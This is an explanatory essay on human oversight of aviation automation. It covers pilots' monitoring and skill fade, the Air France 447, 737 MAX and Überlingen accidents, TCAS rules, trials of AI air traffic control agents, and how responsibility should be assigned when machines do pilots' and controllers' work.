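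When the responsible person cannot reasonably do the checking, the operation can assign fewer machines to each person, provide better information or take some tasks back from the machines. It can also move the responsibility, but that means changing rules as well as equipment. The choice is easier before staffing is settled. A company that plans to have one person oversee five drones because few tasks remain should first count the checks as tasks, then see whether one person can still manage five.

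## Can the responsible person notice a problem and take over in time?

To save a flight when a machine fails, the responsible pilot has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it before the aircraft runs out of height, speed or space. Pilots often succeed, but they have also lost aircraft that could still fly because one of those steps went wrong or took too long. Designers who rely on pilots to catch failures first need them to notice the failures, and researchers disagree about how good people are at that.

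### Are people poor monitors?

Pritchett said in her 2026 talk, "Human operators are poor monitors." Aerospace America reports that she was referring to the 1951 study by Fitts's group. Neogi and colleagues cite the same study for a narrower claim, that people are poor *passive* monitors but not poor monitors in general.

Fitts and his colleagues wrote in a chapter summary that "men, on the whole, are poor monitors". Five pages earlier, they had limited the claim to "certain kinds of tasks", those with long periods of relative inactivity, in which people become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. They concluded that pilots and controllers should have active roles, but accepted that people might be more dependable than machines in some special cases.

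Pritchett represents the summary accurately. The NASA researchers explain the reasoning better, but they wrongly imply that the group never made the general claim. Neither side should put much weight on the 1951 report, because the group listed the idea among hypotheses that still needed testing, and the foreword warned that readers might dispute it.

The two explanations lead to different designs. If people monitor badly whatever the job is like, designers should stop depending on them to do it and have machines watch the people instead. The 1951 group favoured this for basic safety rules, such as never assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. If inactivity is the problem, designers can change the job. The pilot monitoring on the descent into Denver has to call out deviations, answer the radio and confirm altitudes, rather than watch a screen for three hours while nothing happens.

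Pritchett's practical advice fits both views. She suggested giving automation some of the dull work, such as routine radio calls and wide system checks, while keeping pilots engaged and their flying skills intact.

### Attention and awareness

The 1951 group cited the British psychologist Norman Mackworth for evidence on inactivity. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and were asked to report occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

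Mackworth's experiment probably overstates how often an airline pilot would miss a failure, because few cockpits are as uneventful as his clock-watching task and many failures set off an alarm. It applies better to slow problems with no alarm, such as ice building up on one wing. It may also apply to a remote operator watching several aircraft that need no action for long periods, although busy agents also missed checks in the drone-delivery simulation.

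A pilot can also be wide awake and know too little to take over. Fitts and his colleagues argued that an air traffic controller could not make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before. An alarm can get someone's attention but cannot provide this knowledge of recent events.

Evidence from real flights appears in the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The group brought together the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' representatives and academics. They went through investigators' reports on accidents and on major incidents, which were serious events that the crews had managed to survive, and recorded the problems in each:

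| Problem | Accidents | Major incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on automation reduced the pilots' awareness of the situation | 58% | 40% |
| Pilots were "out of the loop" and unprepared to take control | 54% | 50% |
| The automation did something unexpected or unexplained | 46% | 60% |
| Displays showed the current state but no trend | 27% | 30% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% |

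Pilots were out of the loop almost as often in the major incidents as in the accidents, so they can clearly recover from that position. The figures cannot show how much harder being out of the loop makes recovery, because the group had only small sets of reports and investigators differ in what they look for.

The missing trend information matters because the crew lose time without it. Suppose that, on the approach to Denver, the autothrottle slips into a mode that leaves the engines at idle. The aircraft slows from 140 knots by one knot per second, and below 115 knots it is too slow and too low to recover, so it reaches that limit in 25 seconds. If the engines need eight seconds to reach full power, the crew have 17 seconds to see that the speed is falling, realise that the autothrottle will not correct it, and push the throttles forward.

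Reaction time is a small part of the time needed to notice a problem and take over. The disoriented pilots in the 1951 report took about a second and a half to start moving the controls, but they knew they would have to level the aircraft. The crew in this example would spend most of their time finding out that there is a problem and who should deal with it. An arrow on the speed display showing the predicted speed in ten seconds could save them several seconds. If they spent ten seconds wondering whether the autothrottle was about to add power, they would use up more than half of the time they have.

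### Skills that fade

A pilot who decides to take over has to fly the aircraft by hand, perhaps after months of letting the autopilot do most of the flying. The working group found manual handling errors in more than 60 per cent of the accidents. Accidents with these errors also tended to involve difficulty flying by hand just after the automation had been in control, poor coordination between the pilots and inadequate training.

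This doesn't prove that automation had weakened the pilots' skills. Almost every group the working group interviewed mentioned a possible decline, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines did not usually collect data on manual skill. The interviewees also disagreed about which skills were declining. One study the working group cites, by Veillette and colleagues in 1995, did find statistically significant differences between the control inputs of pilots of more and less automated aircraft, especially in abnormal situations. That is better evidence than an instructor's impression, but comparing two groups of pilots cannot show that an individual pilot's skill declined over time.

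In a line operations safety audit, trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and record what crews have to deal with. They found that when an approach was outside the limits for a stable descent, crews abandoned it and climbed away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, only 3 per cent of the time. In 98 per cent of those go-arounds, the aircraft exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for its flaps. A slight overspeed is far from an accident, but pilots told the working group that an ordinary go-around with all engines working is surprisingly hard, because a light aircraft at high power quickly reaches the altitude where it has to level off.

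Pilots' thinking skills can fade too. The ACT ARC committee warns that pilots can lose skill and engagement when software handles information for them, such as performance calculations. The complexity of these systems also makes it harder for pilots to notice when information is late, incomplete or degraded. A pilot who no longer estimates the landing distance may accept a wrong figure, even while flying the aircraft well.

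Practice is the obvious remedy, and the FAA has encouraged pilots to keep up their manual flying. How much this helps depends on what they practise. Many trainers told the working group that the hand-flown exercises in recurrent training were so familiar and repetitive that they might not measure a pilot's underlying skill. One airline had added a simulator session for every pilot and changed its automation policy to encourage more hand flying. Neither measure would necessarily prepare a pilot to take over without warning, as a failure usually requires.

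### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the crew noticed the emergency almost at once but never understood it.

The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, and the captain had recently left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. Within a couple of seconds, one of the two copilots announced that he had the controls. Soon afterwards the crew said that they had lost the speed readings.

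The aircraft was still flying normally, and holding its usual pitch and power would have kept it flying until the probes cleared about a minute later. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the ocean less than three minutes later.

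This crew had to work out what was happening from contradictory evidence, and the equipment made that harder. Better vigilance would not have helped them. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the data behind the stall warning as invalid and silenced the warning. When one copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. The other copilot could not easily see his colleague's sidestick inputs, so he was badly placed to challenge them.

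Skill also played a part. The BEA found that neither copilot had been trained in manual handling or the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude. Other crews in similar aircraft had lost their speed readings to ice and flown on safely, so the failure was survivable, but those successes may have made it look easier to handle than it was. The working group later noted that airlines could readily train pilots to fly by attitude and power when sensors fail, and that this could be very effective.

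Air France 447 is also a warning about relying on a captain in reserve. The captain, the most experienced pilot, was a few steps away and came back quickly. But he returned to an aircraft in a state none of the pilots had seen before, without having seen how it got there, and had to work out what was happening from instruments his colleagues already found baffling.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents raise a different problem because the designers had made specific assumptions about what a crew would do. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

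Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If a sensor showed that the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used only one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down even though the aircraft's attitude was normal.

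Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would quickly recognise the problem, counter it with the control column and electric trim switches, and, if it continued, use an existing procedure to cut off power to the stabiliser's motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in a 2019 report and found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. Pilots in the tests therefore did not face the failure's other effects, including a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

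There was also evidence that even a prepared pilot could be slow to react. A 2020 report by a US House committee describes an early simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation. The pilot considered the result catastrophic.

The Lion Air crew noticed the effects immediately. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain countered MCAS more than twenty times with his trim switches. But the manuals did not describe MCAS, and the crew never identified why the nose kept dropping. The captain then handed control to the first officer, apparently without explaining what he had been doing to keep the aircraft level. The first officer trimmed less than the captain had, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

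A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut off power to the stabiliser motor and reached Jakarta. A crew could therefore get every step right, but a designer cannot assume that every crew will do the same, particularly without a third pilot.

By the time of the Ethiopian accident, Boeing and the FAA had told pilots how to respond. The crew recognised the problem and cut off power to the stabiliser motor. But they could not move the stabiliser back with the manual wheel, because it was already pushing the nose down hard and the aircraft was flying very fast. They appear to have restored power, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off.

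Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. The NTSB commented that the Ethiopian final report included too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. It argued that following the procedures would have saved the aircraft. That may be right, but it is a poor defence of the design, because the crew had to diagnose the fault amid several alarms and control their speed within a few minutes of take-off, before the correct action became physically too hard to carry out.

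A designer who relies on the pilot to rescue an aircraft should therefore test the whole failure, with every alarm it sets off, on pilots who don't know what is coming. Such a test measures the total time for all four steps. It could also show whether a correct response still works if it comes ten seconds late.

### The flights that pilots save

These accidents give a distorted picture of pilots, because faults that the crew resolves don't lead to years-long investigations. The working group complained that data on what pilots do right is rarely collected. The available data suggests that pilots constantly handle problems well. Only one flight in ten finishes as the crew planned it and entered it in the flight management system, and almost 60 per cent of normal flights involve adverse weather.

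Malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights, according to a figure from Pritchett reported in Aerospace America, which matches the working group's figure from cockpit observations. Most of these malfunctions are presumably minor. The group identified malfunctions as a threat in more than half of the major incidents, but as a factor in only 15 per cent of the accidents.

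The magazine reversed this comparison in its account of the talk. It reported that just over half of *accidents* involve a technical failure that the pilots cannot resolve. The working group's figure of just over half is for major incidents, in which the pilots coped. The correct version supports Pritchett's argument better than the printed one. However, the group was studying how crews manage an aircraft's path, so its accidents are not a sample of all accidents.

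The figures on improvisation from Neogi and colleagues come from the same study. They report malfunctions in 55 per cent of the major incidents, and no defined procedure in over 45 per cent of the incidents with malfunctions. The first figure is consistent with the working group's "over 50%". The second is less certain, because the group treated the lack of a procedure as a separate issue and apparently counted it as a share of all the major incidents, rather than only those with malfunctions.

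The group's percentages for major incidents rise in steps of five, which suggests that there were about 20 incidents. If so, 11 involved malfunctions, and the crew had no procedure in either five of those 11 or nine of the 20, depending on how the figure is read. Either way, pilots had to improvise in a substantial share of these incidents, but there are far too few of them to estimate how often this happens across airline flying.

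Two of the working group's examples show crews improvising. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suffered an upset north-west of Perth after software allowed a faulty motion sensor to feed false data to the flight computer and the autopilot. The aircraft's documents gave the crew no specific guidance, yet they brought it back safely. As on the 737 MAX, the automation had acted on bad sensor data and the crew had no description of the fault. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power low on the approach to Heathrow. The crew could not restore power, but they kept the wings level until the aircraft hit the ground.

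The British Airways crew could still change how the flight ended, even though they could not save the aircraft. When a designer classifies a failure as one the pilot cannot fix, the pilot may still be able to affect the outcome.

Regulators also rely on pilots to handle more routine problems. The working group notes that some holding patterns stored in flight management systems are wrong and that pilots are expected to catch the errors. The FAA may approve less precise or less reliable equipment because it assumes a pilot will make up for its weaknesses. A manufacturer that removes the pilot, or gives the pilot too little information to catch such problems, would have to replace this protection as well as the flying.

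### Failures no pilot can correct

Some failures leave the pilot with nothing useful to do. Neogi and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic fault in the system that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor eVTOL aircraft, and say it is unclear what, if anything, the pilot could do. Software continually adjusts the rotors to keep the aircraft stable. The pilot's hand controls only send requests to that software, so they are no help if it fails.

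They also describe three situations in which engineers should not count on the pilot to deal with a fault: when there is too little time to respond, when the pilot cannot keep track of the situation well enough, and when the pilot's skills have faded too far. More training might help with faded skills, but it would not help a pilot who has half a second to respond or whose controls have no effect.

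The FAA's four categories of automation help to show what oversight can mean for each task:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | Not while it is operating | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

None of the categories describes automation that the pilot must monitor but cannot take over from. Yet a manufacturer could easily create such a system by putting a rotor-control display in front of the pilot and calling it human oversight. If the automation failed, the pilot would see that the aircraft was about to crash but could not take control to prevent it.

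The FAA says that automation in the autonomous category must recognise and respond correctly to every possible operating condition, because nobody can intervene in the task. A manufacturer may be tempted to avoid this demanding standard by claiming that the pilot supervises the rotors. The manufacturer should have to name the action the pilot would take and show that it works in the time available.

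A person can still oversee other parts of the flight. Before take-off, the pilot or operator can ground an aircraft with a suspect component, refuse to fly in strong winds or choose a route with more places to land. In the air, a warning that one rotor's motor is overheating could give the pilot time to land before the motor fails. If the aircraft has an emergency parachute and is high enough for it to work, the pilot could deploy it even after losing control of the rotors.

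Each of these requires acting before the control system fails or having a separate means of survival. If rotor control fails while the aircraft is hovering beside a rooftop, the people on board depend on the engineers who designed and tested the system.

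## What changes when machines take over controllers' work?

A controller who takes over from a machine may have a dozen aircraft to understand and can move each of them only by instructing its pilot, whereas a pilot who takes over has one aircraft to understand and the controls within reach. The machine also stores the plan for all the controller's aircraft, and the controller may have to take over that plan at short notice.

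### One plan for many aircraft

Controllers work in sectors, which are blocks of airspace with set boundaries. Their first duty is to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which is called separation. In the first course for trainees at NATS, the UK's leading air traffic service provider, the minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), NATS also teaches a stricter habit, that each instruction should leave the aircraft safely apart even if the controller never issues another.

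When an aircraft needs to climb through the level of another that will cross its path, controllers are taught to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the crossing aircraft, or to turn that aircraft first. They could instead clear the full climb and plan to turn the crossing aircraft later, but that depends on the controller remembering, the radio being free and the pilot turning promptly. Two aircraft at the same level, 40 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other at 480 knots each, lose their 5-mile separation in a little over two minutes. If one of them is 1,000 feet lower, the controller has no deadline for turning either aircraft.

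The controller still has to remember that the aircraft has not finished climbing, and get it to the level agreed with the neighbouring sector before it enters that sector. Flight progress strips record the instructions already given, but much of what the controller intends to do next is only in their head.

Carvell and colleagues say that today's tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts without suggesting what to do about them. ICAO's (2016) air traffic management procedures require a controller who gets a short-term conflict alert, a warning that two aircraft may come too close, to assess the situation without delay and act if necessary. Aviation has long had one machine that does tell people what to do, but its instructions go to pilots.

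### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is a last defence against collisions that works independently of air traffic control. Equipment on each aircraft interrogates the transponders of others nearby, usually within about 14 nautical miles, and estimates how soon they will be at their closest. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to national authorities that uses the general name ACAS, describes two kinds of warning:

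- **Traffic advisory:** 15 to 48 seconds before the closest point, TCAS alerts the crew to the other aircraft. Pilots must not manoeuvre on this warning alone, as an ACAS II Bulletin stresses.
- **Resolution advisory:** 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, TCAS instructs the crew to climb or descend, or to do so faster.

The timings come from 1997 training material and vary with altitude. TCAS never instructs a crew to turn, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate, so one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". A crew that ignores its advisory loses this protection and limits what TCAS can do for the other aircraft.

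On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both. The timeline comes from the German accident investigators, in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
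| 50 | Both crews got a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller began instructing the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's pilot began to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switched off the autopilot and began to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot said that TCAS was calling for a climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down" |
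| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew told the controller about their TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev's actual descent would have taken it about 1,100 feet below the Boeing.

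The controller did not know that the crews had received advisories separate from the controller's instructions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that the Tupolev's crew never mentioned theirs. The Boeing's crew reported theirs too late to help. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the conflicting traffic was on their right when it was on their left, which could have made them wonder whether there was another aircraft.

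The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also blamed the organisations behind them. For years, the Swiss service provider had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while a colleague rested. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The 1997 training material already advised pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it, but ICAO's rules of the air described the system as helping the pilot in command to choose the best course of action. A crew could reasonably read ICAO's wording as leaving the choice to them.

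ICAO received another warning after two wide-bodied aircraft nearly collided over Japan in January 2001. In their report, published 11 days after the Überlingen collision, the investigators asked ICAO to stress the importance of following an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

### When the controller's responsibility stops

The BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for pilots to follow the advisory without delay and report it to the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time left to avoid a collision. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 to give the advisory precedence.

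Under the UK's version of the current rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must immediately follow a resolution advisory from the aircraft's collision avoidance system, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

ICAO's procedures also say what happens to the controller's responsibility:

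1. It ends when an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, or when the pilot reports one. The controller is then no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from any others that its manoeuvre directly affects.
2. After the pilot's report, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".
3. It resumes when the controller acknowledges that the aircraft is back on its clearance. If the crew report that they are still returning to it, the controller can instead issue a new clearance, and responsibility resumes once the crew acknowledge that.

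This rule explicitly fixes a mismatch between authority and responsibility. Without it, the controller would be responsible for separation while pilots followed instructions that the controller had not given and might not know about. The rule removes that responsibility for as long as the controller lacks the information and means to exercise it. Responsibility does not pass to TCAS, because ICAO's rules of the air keep the pilot in command responsible for the manoeuvre that will best avoid a collision.

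The rule for pilots also works when the controller does not know that an aircraft has left its level. Under today's rules, the Zurich controller's responsibility for separating the two aircraft would have ended when the Boeing left its level. He would not have known that, and could still have repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, but its crew would have had to climb anyway.

Such a strict rule is workable partly because a TCAS advisory has an unmistakable beginning, calls for a climb, a descent or a change in the rate of either, and usually ends within about a minute. The pilot announces the end in a standard phrase. Controllers must also provide separation as if TCAS did not exist, so they cannot rely on it to resolve conflicts.

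ICAO has taken a similar approach to systems that warn pilots directly when a runway is unsafe to enter. Pilots must wait when they get a warning, even if the controller has cleared them to proceed. But if they have already begun to act on the clearance, ICAO leaves them to judge what is best, since stopping on a runway may also be dangerous.

Even the TCAS rule is unclear when an aircraft obeying TCAS climbs towards a third aircraft that has had no advisory. ICAO's wording could mean that the controller is no longer responsible for separating the third aircraft either. *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, by EUROCONTROL (the European air traffic organisation) and DFS (the German service provider), reports that their lawyers thought this undesirable, because the third aircraft could briefly lose the controller's help just when it needed it. The lawyers proposed limiting the exemption to aircraft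 with advisories. Under the US rule, in *TCAS Resolution Advisories*, controllers must keep instructing nearby aircraft unless those crews say that they are responding to an advisory too.

### Machines that control for longer

Researchers now want machines to do more of the controller's ordinary work. A machine could suggest how to resolve a conflict, send clearances itself, or control a whole sector. According to Carvell and colleagues, ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype, has come closest to automating these decisions, but it is not yet in operation and uses hand-written rules of thumb rather than recent AI techniques.

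Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They wanted to judge machines by the standards that trainee controllers face, because academic studies often simplify the job until it no longer resembles the real one. They recreated exercises from NATS's five-month basic course in a computer model of the airspace and tested two agents:

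- **Hawk** follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training material.
- **Falcon** plans a path for every aircraft, then repeatedly adjusts the paths to find a safe and efficient combination.

Each agent controlled three simulated sessions of 30 minutes while a NATS instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor then used the reports to grade each skill. The researchers tested both agents in January 2025, revised Hawk and tested it again in August:

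| Skill | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A trainee must be satisfactory in every skill to pass, so both agents failed. In the sessions that the quoted safety comments cover, neither agent let two aircraft get closer than the minimum separation, but the assessor marked both down for not *ensuring* separation. The assessor found six such failures by Hawk, as well as one unsafe clearance. In some cases, the aircraft stayed apart only because of later events. A test that counted only losses of separation would have missed these failures.

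The grading seems fairly sound. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 sessions, some controlled by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors agreed with each other well beyond chance, and about as consistently when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

Some of Hawk's improvement may not carry over to new traffic, because its developers had read detailed criticism of the first test and the second apparently used the same three exercises. The exercises were also easier than real control, because the agents sent instructions through software instead of speaking to pilots, and the researchers had fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. No controller worked alongside either agent, so the trial didn't test how well a person could supervise them.

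Project Bluebird also plans a live shadow trial, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). In a shadow trial, an agent normally receives real traffic data while human controllers remain in charge, and the agent's decisions do not reach the aircraft. The trial would expose the agent to real weather and slow replies from pilots. But it could not fully show how the agent's plan would have worked, because the aircraft would be following the controllers' plan.

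European researchers have put more emphasis on the controller's part. HAIKU's remote-tower assistant relies on the controller to spot problems, such as an aircraft that fails to leave the runway. Its developers have built a prototype for simulations with licensed controllers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* used the prototype to test whether a list of requirements helped the designers, not whether controllers did better with the assistant. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* gives such projects a useful check, which is to track small shifts in the operator's role and responsibilities as the design develops. Otherwise, a series of minor changes could turn a controller into a supervisor without anyone deciding on it.

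In the United States, staffing has driven much of the discussion. After a controller shortage grounded flights in late October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on the idea that controllers could rely on AI and perhaps eventually be replaced by it. Patrick Arnzen, who runs the flight school Thrust Flight, objected that AI cannot react quickly enough to such complex traffic. Speed seems a weaker objection than safety margin, since TCAS has long reacted within seconds, while the main weakness of the agents in the Bluebird trial was leaving too little margin for things to go wrong.

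### What controllers and service providers want

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) rejects the idea that its members oppose all change. It says in *The future of Air Traffic Management* that controllers face changes nearly every week. Its detailed views appear in the *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026), which it presented to its annual conference in April.

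The working group sees promise in using AI to better predict weather and traffic and to process speech and images. It doubts that AI will help as much with separation. It wants machines to give controllers information, recommendations and explanations, while controllers make the final decisions. An assistant that forecasts turbulence would fit this position, but an agent like Hawk running a sector would not.

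IFATCA objects mainly to automation that handles routine traffic and leaves the rare, difficult cases to controllers who are out of practice. It therefore wants controllers to keep setting the strategy and following the traffic, with clear fallback procedures and training for when a tool fails. It would accept extra workload from a new tool only if the tool brought a real improvement in safety.

The federation asked in IFATCA (2025) what liability controllers would have if they were "compelled to obey the machine's orders". The 2026 report says controllers cannot reasonably be "fully accountable" for errors that come from opaque or badly integrated automation. It calls for designers, manufacturers, regulators, service providers and operators to share responsibility according to what each controlled and knew.

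IFATCA represents the controllers who would otherwise take the blame, but its argument does not depend on that. The working group's point that controllers cannot influence a system's design or validation goes too far, because the same is true of their radar. The system's opacity is a better reason. A controller can compare a radar position with a pilot's report, but may have no way to check why a machine selects one solution over another.

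Service providers have practical reasons to want more automation. IFATCA itself notes that people often present AI as a source of capacity and efficiency, and providers short of controllers could use both. Automation might also improve safety. On the Zurich controller's night shift, a machine watching a second workstation might have noticed the conflict sooner. NATS's staff make a more cautious case in the Bluebird paper. They argue that people will trust automation only if it can do the real task, and that testing it against the trainees' syllabus is a way to find out whether it can. NATS has an interest in the project's success, and to its credit, the paper reports failing grades for safety.

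### Can a controller answer for a machine's separation?

A controller can check a machine's solution before acting on it if the machine only suggests it and there is enough time. If the machine suggests stopping a climb 1,000 feet below a crossing aircraft, the controller can see at a glance that this is safe and will stay safe. A suggestion to climb now and turn in three minutes takes longer to check, because the controller must also judge the turn and remember it.

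The way a machine solves problems affects how well people can supervise it. Carvell and colleagues found that Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that controllers learn. These paths might save fuel, but a controller would have to make sense of each one from scratch. Hawk's methods were easier for instructors to recognise, which would probably make its mistakes easier to spot.

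If the machine sends clearances itself, the controller has to notice a bad one before the pilot acts on it, or correct it afterwards. In the Schiphol simulation, a controller who kept responsibility for the crews' work still had to check it, and the same would apply to a machine's work. With several clearances a minute, checking them properly could take as much attention as issuing them.

The hardest case is an agent that runs the whole sector until it fails. The controller would then have to learn where every aircraft was going, which climbs were unfinished and what had been agreed with neighbouring sectors. The time available for this would depend on how the agent had been controlling the traffic. If every aircraft was safely separated without further instructions, the controller might have several minutes. If the agent had left two aircraft converging because it planned to turn one of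 them later, the controller might have less time than it takes to find them on the screen. Hawk's failures to ensure separation are therefore more serious than its record of keeping aircraft apart suggests.

The TCAS solution does not extend to machines that take over controllers' work. When a controller's responsibility ends during a TCAS advisory, each crew has an instruction to follow and only its own aircraft to fly. No pilot could take charge of a sector full of traffic. EUROCONTROL's and DFS's lawyers justify exempting the controller from liability partly on the grounds that the pilot is relying on TCAS instead. A pilot who receives a clearance written by a machine is still relying on air traffic control, and may not know that no person chose it. By that reasoning, someone on the ground should remain responsible for the clearance, though not necessarily the controller who was watching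 the screen.

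## How can responsibility be matched to whoever does the work?

When a machine does a pilot's or controller's work badly, responsibility could fall on the person monitoring it, the company that designed it, the company that operates it or, in theory, the machine itself. The choice affects who has a reason to prevent the next accident. The four options are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose a delivery company has one remote operator overseeing ten drones. (Here "operator" means the person, though US regulators use it for the company.) Each drone lands every 20 minutes, which makes 30 automatic landings an hour. One drone descends towards a wet metal pad beside a clinic. Reflections from the metal cause one of its two height sensors to read zero while the drone is still four metres up. The software registers a landing and stops the rotors. The drone falls and breaks a clinic worker's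 arm.

The two sensors had disagreed for six seconds, and the operator's screen showed this in small type. She could have pressed a button to make the drone climb away, but she was dealing with another drone that had lost its radio link. Even on a quiet day she would struggle to watch every landing. At 30 seconds each, landings would take up only 15 minutes of every hour, but if they came at random times, more than one in three would overlap with another.

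### Keep the pilot responsible

The simplest answer is to keep the law as it is. Under the principle in section 91.3, the operator would be pilot in command of all ten drones and responsible for the landing.

This fits Pritchett's rule that a person can delegate authority, but not responsibility, to a machine. The rule seems fair largely because the person can take the authority back. A captain who dislikes what the autopilot is doing can disconnect it, so leaving it engaged is her decision too. The operator in the control room made no such decision, because she never saw the descent going wrong.

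Aerospace America reports Pritchett's warning that current designs leave automation free to "do what it wants, how it wants", while supervisors have to spot subtle problems and take over instantly, often without a full view of what is happening. Anyone who wants to keep pilots responsible therefore has to guarantee them the means to supervise.

The company could provide some of those means. It could schedule the landings two minutes apart so that none overlap, but this would fail as soon as a drone was late. It could have a colleague take over the other nine drones when one needs attention, much as NASA's researchers recommended for ground staff helping an airliner in difficulty. The most useful change would be for the software to stop the descent whenever the height sensors disagree, hold the drone at a safe height and call the operator. She would then have as long as the battery lasted,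 instead of six seconds. Only the manufacturer can make that change, so a rule that puts all the responsibility on the operator puts pressure on someone who can't make it.

### The moral crumple zone

An operator without these means is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the human in a moral crumple zone protects the technology by absorbing the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled.

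Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France 447. Such cases can show that blame sometimes falls this way, but not how often. Official aviation investigators have looked beyond the nearest human. After the Überlingen collision, the German investigators blamed the Swiss service provider's night staffing as well as the controller, and after the 737 MAX accidents the NTSB examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

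A delivery company investigating a broken arm is unlikely to be so thorough. It might well conclude that the operator failed to monitor the landing. That would be accurate but do little for safety, because another operator with the same ten drones would probably miss the same warning.

There is still a good case for having one accountable person. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous Flight*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for a committee of the standards organisation ASTM International, points out that the operating company does not share the pilot in command's power to break the flight rules in an emergency. The crew therefore don't have to ask which department should decide. Captains who know they will answer for a flight also have a strong reason to refuse an aircraft they consider unsafe, whatever it costs the airline.

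Pritchett's evidence also supports this. She attributes aviation's very high dispatch rate, the share of flights that leave without delay from technical faults, largely to pilots' ability to take over for anything that fails. However, she is describing what pilots can do, and she does not separate the effect of their legal responsibility from the effect of having skilled people at the controls.

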